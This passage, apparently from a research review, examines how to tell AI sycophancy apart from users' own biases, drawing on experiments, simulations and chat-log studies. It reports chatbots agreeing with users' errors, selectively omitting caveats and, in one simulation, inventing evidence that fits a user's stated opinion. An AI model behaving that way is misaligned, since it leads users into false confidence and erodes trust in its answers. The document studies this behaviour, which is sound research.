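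Phrasings that pressured the model without adding evidence, such as "Do not let me down with a wrong answer", also made little difference compared with their milder versions. Seo and colleagues think their results differ from earlier work partly because each of their questions had a single verifiable answer. A disputed question leaves more room for pressure to change the model's answer.

Larger models were better at resisting incorrect opinions, but they weren't consistently better at correcting their own errors. Seo and colleagues therefore argue against using a single rate of changed answers. A model could score well on that measure by never changing its answer.

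### When a model should move towards the user

Agreeing with the user is correct when the evidence available to the model supports her view. That evidence can include what she has just said.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a new housing law exempts basement flats, and a tenant says the law doesn't. If people who make such remarks are right 60 per cent of the time, her remark has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 against the exemption. The model's odds should fall from 4 to about 2.7, a probability of 0.73, so it should keep its answer but be slightly less confident.

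If the tenant says she has just read the law, and people who say this are right 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9. The model's odds should then fall to 4/9, a probability of 0.31, and it should change its answer. The model moves towards the user in both cases, and neither shift is sycophantic. Changing the answer after the first remark would have been excessive. If she only repeats herself, she adds no evidence, and the model shouldn't move again.

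*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that a model's change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By this standard, some of the corrections that Seo and colleagues counted were lucky, because the model adopted an unsupported opinion that happened to be true. Counting right and wrong answers shows how deference affects users, but judging whether the model reasoned well requires an estimate of how reliable its users are.

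The paper also tests whether models treat a user's opinion like anyone else's testimony. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was correct. They attributed the same claim to the user, a neutral third party, an expert, an authoritative reference or a lookup tool.

The apparently credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, and the models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer. So the models responded to how reliable a claim seemed. But they followed the user more often than the neutral third party, so the user had some influence beyond that of the claim itself.

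In another test, the prompt said either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that the models didn't agree only because the user would read the answer. The agreement could still come from training, since a model that learned to agree with users because they rewarded it might keep doing so when no user will see the answer.

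A model that agrees with users less often isn't necessarily a better judge of evidence. In another comparison, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27 per cent of the time. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 was much harder both to mislead and to correct. It looks more resistant to suggestions overall rather than more discriminating, because both models followed the user about four-fifths as often as they followed the credible source.

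Instructions against sycophancy also made the models less willing to follow credible sources, although the instructions mentioned only the user. Setting 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers to zero had a similar effect in two small open-weight models. The models agreed with users' mistakes less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities stayed largely intact, so broad damage probably doesn't explain the change.

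### Numbers in the prompt

Earlier, the tenant told a chatbot that the law would cover 40 per cent of flats, and it answered 60 when it would otherwise have said 80. The chatbot may have deferred to her, or its answer may have moved towards 40 just because the number was in the prompt, as people's estimates moved towards the number on the wheel of fortune.

In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 price recommendations for a new T-shirt from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told the models that the shirt cost $12 to make and that competing premium shirts sold for $40 to $95. Without a suggested price, the median recommendation was $65 for Claude and $58 for GPT. The researchers then added a sentence suggesting one of eight prices, from $10 to $1,000, and attributed the suggestion to one of seven sources,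 including an intern, a manager, the consulting firm McKinsey and another language model.

Both models moved their recommended prices towards plausible suggestions and largely rejected absurd ones. Claude generally gave more weight to more credible sources. For GPT, the source mattered mostly when the suggested price matched the one it would have recommended anyway. Otherwise, the price itself had more influence. Making the product information vaguer or leaving out some of the financial figures changed these results very little.

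The effect was largest when the researchers let the model answer first, then asked whether it was sure and repeated the suggested price and its source. A single such challenge often led Claude to adopt almost exactly the suggested price and write a new justification for it. GPT changed its price more cautiously. The suggestion is the same evidence whether it comes before or after the first answer, so Claude's stronger reaction to the later suggestion is hard to defend. The cause may be the challenge rather than the timing, because "Are you sure?" implies that something is wrong with the answer.

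When the suggested price was plausible but far from Claude's own, Claude's answers after repeated challenges either matched the suggestion or stayed near the original price, with very few in between. Suppose Claude first says $65 and the user suggests $100. If half of the final answers are $100 and half are $65, the average weight of advice is 0.5, although no answer moved halfway. Insufficient adjustment would have produced more prices in between, so Claude seems to have either accepted the suggestion or rejected it.

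This experiment can't fully separate anchoring from deference, because every source, even an intern, might know something about prices. To separate them, a researcher can attribute the same number to a source that can't know anything about the question. Any remaining effect on the answer is then anchoring.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses a design of this kind. Models estimate a quantity after seeing a number that is either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt presents the number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source. Jhang calculates the anchoring index for each version using the logarithms of the estimates and anchors rather than the raw values, because the anchors are multiples of the true value.

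Suppose a city has 60,000 rented flats, so the anchors are 90,000 and 40,000. After seeing the random numbers, a model estimates 66,000 and 60,000, which gives an index of about 0.12. When the same numbers come from the reliable source, it estimates 81,000 and 45,000, which gives about 0.72. The first index measures anchoring. The difference of about 0.6, which Jhang calls source selectivity, measures how much more the numbers influence the model because it trusts the source. This extra influence isn't an error in itself, since a reliable source deserves some trust.

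A researcher could use the same method on the tenant's guess by giving the chatbot the number 40 as random output, as another tenant's guess and as the user's own guess. The effect of the random number would be anchoring, and any further effect of the other tenant's guess would be a response to testimony. If the two tenants seemed equally well informed and the user's guess had a still larger effect, the chatbot would be favouring her because she was the user.

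Models respond to irrelevant numbers. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that high anchors affected several versions of the Llama and Qwen models more than low ones did. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models anchor less. Jhang cites one study of 11 models in which larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible, and another in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to ignore the number.

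Owusu and Feldman also found that models anchored less when they were more confident. Models that were confident but wrong resisted irrelevant numbers as well as accurate models did. If the chatbot had answered 80 despite the tenant's guess of 40, that would have been a sign that it was confident, but not that 80 was correct.

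## Why agreement in conversation records does not show whose bias produced it

Suppose the chatbot's developer keeps a record of the tenant's chat. The tenant writes that she supports rent control, the chatbot describes four cities where rents fell, and she replies that she is now surer of her view. Someone reading the record can't tell whether she believed what she wanted to believe, because a person with no stake in the vote would also have become surer if they thought the four cities were a fair sample.

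### How an unbiased user can be misled

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. She states a hypothesis and the chatbot gives her an example. A neutral chatbot draws the example from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws it from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know that the sycophantic chatbot's example depends on her hypothesis, so she treats the example as independent evidence.

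Suppose the tenant considers two hypotheses. Under the hopeful one, rents fell in three out of four cities with controls, and under the gloomy one, they fell in only one out of four. She gives the hopeful hypothesis a probability of 0.7. A city where rents fell is three times as likely under the hopeful hypothesis, so hearing of one should raise that probability to 0.875. Hearing instead of a city where rents rose should lower it to about 0.44.

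In Batista and Griffiths' model, users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so tenants like her state the hopeful one 70 per cent of the time. The probability that a sycophantic chatbot describes a fall is then

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6,

and the average belief after one example is

0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.4375 = 0.7.

On average, these tenants have learned nothing. The same holds for any set of hypotheses, because the chatbot produces each example exactly as often as the user already expected. In the algebra, that probability appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of Bayes' rule, so it cancels.

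Individual tenants do change their minds, however. If our tenant states the hopeful hypothesis and the chatbot keeps drawing examples from it, eight typical examples would include six falls and two rises, raising her confidence in that hypothesis from 70 to 99.5 per cent. Of 100 tenants who begin at 70 per cent, about 70 end up nearly certain of the hopeful hypothesis and about 30 nearly certain of the gloomy one, whichever is true. If the gloomy one is true, a neutral chatbot would typically describe two falls and six rises, lowering her confidence in the hopeful hypothesis to about 3 per cent.

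She reasons the same way with both chatbots and is mistaken only about where the examples come from. Batista and Griffiths stress that their account does not require confirmation bias or motivated reasoning on her part.

### An experiment with even numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task. Participants received number triplets from an AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, instead of proposing their own. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. They did the same for two more triplets, which the AI chose in one of five ways.

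| Condition | How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Freely, with instructions to validate the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Rule confirming | To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Freely, with no instructions beyond running the task | 5.9% |

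If someone guessed "increases by 2", the confirming AI might show 8-10-12 and the disconfirming AI 2-8-14. Both fit the true rule, but only 2-8-14 shows that the guess is wrong.

Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming AI and by 5.4 points with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming AI and by 56.8 with random sequences, so the random-sequence group must have started at about 57 or higher on average. Everyone had seen the same first sequence, so the default group probably started at a similar level. It would then have ended above 60, although only 5.9 per cent of the group had found the rule.

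The discovery rate was 23.6 percentage points higher with random sequences than with the default AI (95 per cent confidence interval, 13.2 to 34.0). Some of the other comparisons are weaker. The researchers predicted that the confirming AI would lead to fewer discoveries than the disconfirming one, but it did not reliably do so. They also report that the default and confirming conditions were statistically equivalent, but they counted any difference below 11.9 points as equivalent, which is twice the default group's discovery rate.

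The default AI also may not have been sycophantic. After 2-4-6, a sequence such as 8-10-12 is an obvious next example. A model that showed it to everyone, whatever they had guessed, would still have misled people who guessed "increases by 2". Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes, including training on users' approval and a tendency to continue a pattern. A condition in which the AI picked its sequences without seeing the guesses would help to separate these causes.

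More people dropped out of the random-sequence group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. People who found the random sequences baffling may have been more likely to leave. This probably doesn't explain the main result. Even if 16.1 per cent of the random group had left without a final guess and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25 per cent. To reduce these differences in dropout, the researchers departed from their registered plan and recovered partial answers from people who hadn't finished.

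The task took a typical participant about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the rule, so the results may differ for strongly held political beliefs. The experiment also did not measure the participants' own bias. Only the AI's behaviour varied between conditions, so it caused the differences between them, but participants' biased reading of the sequences may have added to the effect in every group.

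The rise in confidence is not evidence of such a bias. Suppose a participant thinks that all the numbers lie between 2 and 20, and that the rules "even numbers going up by 2" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Eight three-number sequences fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one, counting every order and allowing repeats. If the AI picks at random from the sequences that fit, 8-10-12 is 125 times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one. An unbiased participant who trusted the AI to pick at random should go from 50 to over 99 per cent confidence in the narrow rule after seeing it. The actual rise of 9.5 points looks modest by comparison.

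### A longer conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

Outside this experiment, chatbots mix honest answers with sycophantic ones, and users may suspect this. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates such conversations to test whether a perfectly rational user can become confident in something false.

Their example is a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

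1. The user states an opinion. If she gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.6, she says so 60 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as two news headlines.
3. It reports one of them. With probability π it picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent a finding. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
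4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

In the simulation, vaccines are safe, and each piece of evidence supports that conclusion 60 per cent of the time. Users start out 50 per cent confident that vaccines are safe and talk for 100 rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted how often a user reached 99 per cent confidence that vaccines are dangerous.

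If a user believes the chatbot is impartial, each report multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in one direction or the other, so she becomes 99 per cent certain once she has heard 12 more reports against vaccines than for them. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, but it happens to half of users when the chatbot is always sycophantic, because the direction their beliefs take depends only on the opinions they happen to state early on. Even at π = 0.1, false certainty was significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

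Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can support her whenever at least one of the two true findings points the wrong way, which happens in 64 per cent of rounds (1 − 0.6² = 0.64). An impartial chatbot would support her in 40 per cent.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She did much better, though false certainty was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. It became rarer from 0.6 upwards, because a chatbot that nearly always agrees is easy to recognise as sycophantic. For this user, a truthful sycophant was more dangerous than one that invents findings, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

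The simulation shows what can happen to a rational user, but it does not measure how often this happens to real users. The simulated user also has no other source of information, whereas the tenant can read the ballot leaflet or ask a housing economist. Still, the record of such a conversation would look much like a record of motivated reasoning, because in both a user voices a suspicion, gets support for it, and grows surer of something false.

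### Records of harmful conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chats of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers had a language model label each of the 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand. They found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages and markers of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages.

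The conversation records do not establish that the chatbots caused the delusions. A delusional user gives a chatbot more delusions to agree with, and the study has no comparison group of people who came to no harm. If chatbots praise and affirm ordinary users nearly as often, the markers are weak evidence about what went wrong in these 19 cases. Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations, but Moore and colleagues likewise leave the direction of causation open, writing that these topics "could promote or result from" users' over-engagement.

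Larger samples have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their lives. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 18 per cent of the conversations in which users pushed back against Claude and in 9 per cent of the others. Anthropic thinks pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. That is plausible, given how models respond to challenges in experiments, but people who push back may also tell more one-sided stories, or talk for longer and so give the model more chances to be sycophantic. Anthropic says that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

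### When choices cannot reveal a bias

More records would not necessarily help. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for one kind of bias, an observer who sees only a user's choices cannot tell whether the user is biased, however long the observer watches.

Suppose the tenant puts a question to either chatbot A or chatbot B every day. A gives a good answer 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. The tenant is a lenient judge. She recognises 90 per cent of good answers as good, but she also takes 30 per cent of bad answers for good ones. The share of answers that seem good to her is therefore

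- for A: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66
- for B: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54.

Her neighbour judges every answer correctly but uses two better chatbots, which give good answers 66 and 54 per cent of the time. Both women start with the same beliefs about their chatbots and choose between them by Thompson sampling, a standard rule that Biechy and colleagues use. Each day, the user draws a plausible success rate for each chatbot from her current beliefs and picks the chatbot with the higher draw. She therefore mostly returns to the chatbot that has worked better, but sometimes tries the other.

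On the first day, the two women are equally likely to choose A. Each of them, if she chooses it, has a 66 per cent chance of getting an answer that seems good to her. They are therefore equally likely to hold any given belief on the second day, and equally likely to choose A again. The same is true of every later day, so any sequence of choices is as probable for the tenant as for her neighbour. An observer who sees only the choices, and starts out 50 per cent sure that he is watching the biased user, will still be 50 per cent sure after a thousand days.

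In simulations, two machine-learning classifiers and a statistically optimal rule each identified the biased user about 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. An observer who also saw the true outcomes could tell the users apart. In the example, an observer would need to know which answers were good.

The theorem applies only if the observer does not know how good the options are. If he knew that A is right 60 per cent of the time, the neighbour's situation would no longer be a possible explanation. The theorem also assumes that he sees only choices, whereas a chat record includes what the user wrote. If the tenant quotes the ballot leaflet and then dismisses it for no reason, the record contains some evidence of bias that the theorem leaves out.

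The bias in the theorem is also fixed. The tenant is equally lenient towards every answer, whatever she believes, so her bias is not confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues model confirmation bias separately, as a tendency to mistake failures for successes that grows with the user's confidence in an option. They prove that such a user can get stuck on the worse option forever, but they leave open whether the bias could be detected from her choices alone. The theorem therefore doesn't show that confirmation bias is undetectable in records.

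### Testing a user by making an option fail

Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect this kind of confirmation bias by intervening to make one option fail repeatedly and checking whether the user gives it up.

Suppose a user expects an option to succeed five times in six, and holds that belief about as firmly as if she had seen six results. She is then made to choose the option 16 times, and it fails each time. If she is unbiased, she now counts 5 successes in 22 results and expects success 23 per cent of the time. If she is biased enough to take all 16 failures for successes, she counts 21 in 22 and expects success 95 per cent of the time. The unbiased user will probably switch to something else, while the biased one will probably stay. In the researchers' simulations, about 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types well. It took about 27 rounds when the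 user chose freely and the observer made the option fail whenever she picked it.

These figures assume a bias so extreme that a user who expects success five times in six recognises only about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked in some simulations with a much weaker bias, where she would at first recognise about one failure in 12, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work there. When the bias was slightly weaker still, the version that let users choose freely did not separate the types within 600 rounds.

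Forcing failures can also leave a fixed bias completely undetected. If a user overlooks some good answers but never mistakes a bad one for a good one, she will respond to the failures exactly as her unbiased counterpart does. The lenient tenant does mistake some bad answers for good ones, so her responses no longer match her neighbour's exactly, but the researchers leave open which interventions would identify her.

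No people took part in any of this. A real user might keep returning to a failing option out of habit, or because she thinks the failures come from a temporary fault. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice and that nobody should fabricate outcomes to test users. A chatbot that tested the tenant by giving her false information about housing law could do more harm than the bias the test was meant to detect.

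### Running the conversation again

A developer can test the model's side of a recorded conversation without any of these problems. *SWAY* (2026) treats sycophancy as a claim about what the model would have said if the user had taken a different stance. The tenant can't have the same conversation twice, but the developer can remove her opinion from the record, as in the hidden-view condition, and generate the model's answer again.

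One new answer isn't enough to show that the user influenced the model, because a model often varies its answers anyway. For *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models. Each replay contained a question, an answer the model had already given, and a line in which the user objected to the answer or expressed an opinion about it. The model then had to answer again. A matched control left out only the user's line. Huang and Zhang measured the line's effect as the difference between how often the model changed its answer with the line and without it.

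The control matters because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26 per cent of its answers to some arithmetic problems without any pushback. If a model changed 40 per cent of its answers after an objection and 26 per cent without one, the objection would account for only 14 of the 40 percentage points.

The effect of pushback also varied with its form and the model. On moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its answer 38.1 points more often, while a mild challenge that named no alternative added only 4.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 2.9 and 15.2 points. A developer who removed only the tenant's stated opinion could therefore miss the effect of the tenant later asking whether the chatbot was sure.

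Her view may also appear outside the current chat. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then generated new answers with and without each student's history. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received a memory profile, a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the student, its advice was overly agreeable 45 per cent more often. The increase was 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

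A good control would remove only the tenant's view from her history and keep the facts and the length. The history may include facts that should affect the answer, such as the age of her building. Some models also became more agreeable after a long artificial conversation that no user had written (Llama 4 Scout by 15 per cent), so part of the change can come from the length or style of the context.

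Suppose the developer does all this and runs the tenant's question 100 times in each version. A serious caveat about rent control is missing from 80 answers with her opinion in the record and from 50 without it. This increase of 30 percentage points is a clear sign of sycophancy. At least 30 of the 80 omissions must be due to her opinion, and at most 50 can be, since only 50 answers included the caveat without it. The other omissions would have happened anyway, so the test doesn't prove that her opinion caused the omission in the answer she received.

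The reruns also don't show whether the caveat would have kept the tenant's confidence from rising to 85 per cent. Her later messages don't help, because she wrote them in reply to the original answer. A developer could have another model play the tenant and reply to the new answer, but the result would depend on how biased the developer assumed she was. To measure how people respond to the caveat, researchers have to choose at random who sees it.

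## Experimental designs that separate user bias from sycophancy

In an ordinary chat, a user's view may change both the answer they get and how they judge it. Researchers can separate these effects by controlling what the model receives, what the user reads, or both.

A quantity is identifiable if data from an experiment could, in principle, determine it. Six experimental designs each identify a different part of the process.

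### Pre-written answers with a random stance

In the simplest design, researchers instead of a model write two answers in advance, one saying that rent control lowers city-wide rents and one saying that it doesn't, and match them for length, tone and detail. They ask each participant for her view and then randomly assign her one of the answers. The answer can't have adapted to her, so if participants accept answers that agree with their views more often than answers that don't, the difference, called the congruence effect, comes from the readers.

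The match between the texts needn't be perfect. If the answer in favour of rent control is more convincing, supporters will seem more biased than they are and opponents less biased. The two errors cancel if the researchers give both groups equal weight.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested an AI that confirmed or contradicted people's diagnoses, and gave every participant both kinds of answer. Comparing each participant's responses to the two kinds controls for differences in how trusting people are, though seeing both also gives participants more chances to notice the pattern.

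An answer can support a user's decision for reasons she doesn't share. A tenant who supports rent control because it keeps her neighbours in their homes may dislike an answer that supports it mainly because it annoys landlords. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gave each participant three AI advisers built from her own values. One matched both the decision her values favoured and the reasons for it, another only the decision, and the third only the reasons. The experiment can therefore show how much shared reasons add when the participant already welcomes the decision. It would need a fourth adviser that matched neither to show how much shared reasons add when the decision is unwelcome.

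Experiments that use pre-written answers can't measure sycophancy, because no model is responding to the participant. They also can't separate the effect of motive from that of prior belief, unless the participant finds both answers equally plausible, as in Thaler's experiments.

### Stance crossed with correctness

If researchers vary both whether an answer is correct and whether it agrees with the user, they can check whether people accept wrong answers because they like what those answers say. Outside the laboratory, correctness and agreement tend to go together, since an accurate chatbot will mostly agree with a well-informed user.

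In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) separated user bias from sycophancy through their choice of questions. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions that the participant had got right and two that she had got wrong. A "helpful" assistant always argued for the correct answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, so each agreed with the participant in two of those four conversations.

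In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Both assistants now argued for the wrong answer. When the researchers had revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the previously helpful assistant persuaded 67 per cent of people and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Differences in how often the assistants had agreed with people can't explain this gap. Without the feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The conversations alone don't seem to have taught people which assistant to trust.

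However, researchers can't vary an AI's stance and its correctness completely independently. An AI that agrees with a user who is right must also be right, and if the question has only two options, so must an AI that disagrees with a user who is wrong. With two options, researchers therefore can't compare mistakes that support and contradict the same user's answer to the same question.

Questions with more than two answer options help separate an AI's agreement with users from its accuracy. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a plan for 800 American adults to answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI's answer to 30 of them. When a participant is wrong, the AI agrees with her about 45% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. It gives the correct answer about 44% and 47% of the time, and a different wrong answer about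 11% and 28%. The AI is almost equally accurate in both groups but agrees much more often in the first.

For participants who were wrong, the plan isolates the effect of agreement by comparing wrong AI answers that agree with them to wrong AI answers that don't. It isolates the effect of correctness by comparing wrong and correct AI answers that both disagree with them. These effects can't be separated for participants who were right. The plan also pairs each answer with one of ten explanation templates, so answers that agree with the participant aren't systematically better written.

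Half the participants see the correct answer before they rate the AI's. This addresses the problem of prior belief, because a participant who knows that two answers are wrong has no reason to think the one that matches her own answer is more accurate. If she still rates it higher, she may like agreement, or she may think her own mistake was easier to make and so judge an AI that made it less harshly.

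These designs measure how people respond to each combination of stance and correctness, but not how often a real model would produce it. Caprini and colleagues plan to estimate that frequency separately.

### The hidden-view condition

To measure the model's shift, researchers have to use answers that the model itself generates. They can ask every tenant to type her view into a box, then randomly assign whether the software adds that view to her question. Tenants in both groups do the same task, and only the prompt sent to the model differs.

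The answers show how much more often the model supports a tenant's view when the prompt includes it, and the tenants' reactions show the total effect of including it. But this design doesn't isolate the congruence effect, because which answers are congruent depends on the model's output. If the model contradicts tenants mainly when the evidence against them is strong, comparing congruent with incongruent answers also compares cases where that evidence is weak with cases where it is strong.

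A shift in the model's answer is also not necessarily an error. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion, and with the user's. It then measures how much the log-odds change (about 1.39 if the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.8) and whether the opinion moves the model closer to or further from the answer that Bayes' rule gives. Both measures use the no-opinion condition as the baseline, but the second also requires a way to work out the Bayesian answer.

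If a topic makes little sense without an opinion, researchers can have the user state each side in separate conversations. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) calls a model sycophantic on a topic if it agrees with both sides more than 60 per cent of the time, and opinionated if its agreement rates differ by more than 40 points. This avoids mistaking a model's own opinion for sycophancy, but a model can be both opinionated and sycophantic. For example, a model that agrees with 95 per cent of users who prefer remote work and 54 per cent of users who prefer the office counts only as opinionated, because the gap is 41 points and 54 per cent is below the cut-off for sycophancy. But if every reply takes a side, the model supports remote work in 95 per cent of replies to the first group and 46 per cent of replies to the second, a 49-point shift due to the user's view alone. The paper also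 includes an analysis that doesn't rely on these cut-offs.

The wording of the test can also affect the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a benchmark in which a scripted user objects to a model's answer. Moving one part of the prompt between the objection and the original question changed how two models compared on the same questions. *SWAY* reduces this risk by varying the grammar and strength of the user's assumption as well as its direction.

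### Showing one user an answer written for another

Suppose a tenant says she supports rent control and a landlord says he opposes it, and both then ask a model the same question about rents. The model answers each of them. The researchers toss a coin to decide whether each person reads the answer written for them or the one written for the other.

With enough such pairs, the researchers can make two comparisons. If tenants accept the answers written for tenants more often than those written for landlords, the texts caused the difference, because the researchers assigned them at random. If tenants and landlords judge the same text differently, the cause may be the readers' views or anything else that distinguishes the two groups, such as their knowledge of housing law.

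The researchers could also replace the landlord's answer with one written in the hidden-view condition. They would then measure the effect of tailoring compared with no tailoring, instead of the difference between two tailored answers.

Participants may be able to tell from an answer's wording that it was written for someone else, as a landlord would on reading "As you say, tenants need protection". Removing such remarks solves this problem but also removes some of the sycophancy that the researchers want to study.

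In their replication, Marcoccia and colleagues used part of this design by giving participants answers saved from the first experiment. They weren't studying sycophancy, so no group read an answer tailored to its members' opinions, but the same method would work for tailored answers.

### Flattery with the stance fixed

Researchers can study flattery alone by adding a compliment to half of a set of pre-written answers and changing nothing else. This measures the effect of praise, but not the effect of a model changing its stance.

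In a live chat it is harder to change only one thing. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o. They chose this topic after a pretest in which opinion was fairly evenly divided, with 45 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against. They instructed the chatbot to be either complimentary or neutral, and either to adopt the user's view or to keep giving both sides. They tested all four combinations and gave every version the same background material, so that none had better facts to draw on.

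Even so, each instruction changed more than one thing. The neutral chatbot had to sound professional as well as avoid praise, and Sun and Wang acknowledge that this may confuse neutrality with formality. The version that adopted the user's view gave only the arguments for that view, while the comparison version gave arguments on both sides. Any difference between their effects could come from hearing agreement or from hearing only one side. A third version that gave only the opposing arguments would help to separate these two explanations.

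It is also unclear how different the two tones seemed to participants. On a seven-point scale for warmth and praise, they rated the complimentary chatbot at 4.97 and the neutral one at 4.81. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but a gap of 0.16 points should not be significant with the standard errors it gives (0.11 for each average). One of the figures may be a misprint. If the gap was that small, the experiment would provide little evidence about flattery.

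*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* makes a related distinction, between validation and a one-sided choice of facts.

### The no-chat control

None of the designs so far shows what users would have believed without an answer. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a propaganda experiment in which 47 per cent of people who read an article supporting a claim agreed with it, compared with about 24 per cent of people who read no article. The article therefore accounted for about half of the agreement.

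When some participants see no answer, researchers have to compare beliefs or decisions, because those participants have nothing to accept or reject. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 American adults make ten decisions each, drawn from a list of 30, such as how much to invest in a fund or share with a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide at once, chat with an ordinary chatbot, or chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. If people with opposite leanings end up further apart after a chat than without one, the chat has pushed them in the directions they were already leaning.

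This identifies the total effect of the chat, which combines useful information, the model's slant, the user's interpretation of both, and at least two and a half minutes to think. To measure the slant on its own, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their chatbots 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task. They estimated from a regression that the ordinary chatbot mentioned about 31 per cent of the possible arguments for the user's leaning and about 20 per cent of those against it. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were about 42 and 8 per cent.

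Over full conversations, the ordinary chatbot mentioned about 40 per cent of the supporting arguments and 26 per cent of the opposing ones. The paper describes this as a 29-point difference, but that number is the sum of two gaps of about 14 points, one for the arguments on each side. The full conversations also measure the model less cleanly, since what participants wrote may have steered it.

Researchers can give the control group a task too. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbot users with people who searched the internet. This comparison measures what a chatbot adds over the research people would otherwise have done, which is often the more practical question.

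A control group can also stand in for people's first answers. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose option A without advice and 80 per cent choose it when an AI recommends it. The advice could have raised the share by 40 percentage points and raised it by 20, so the acceptance rate is 0.5. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this approach for studies that didn't record a first answer. It sets the rate to zero where people moved away from the advice. This keeps the rates between 0 and 1 but makes them too high on average when the advice has little effect, because chance movements away from the advice no longer offset those towards it.

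| Design | What stays fixed | What researchers randomise | What becomes identifiable | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written answers | The texts | Which side the answer supports | Users' congruence effect | The model's shift; motive as against prior belief |
| Stance crossed with correctness | The style of the explanations | Whether the AI agrees and whether it is right | Effects of agreement and correctness, at least for users who were wrong | How often a real model produces each combination |
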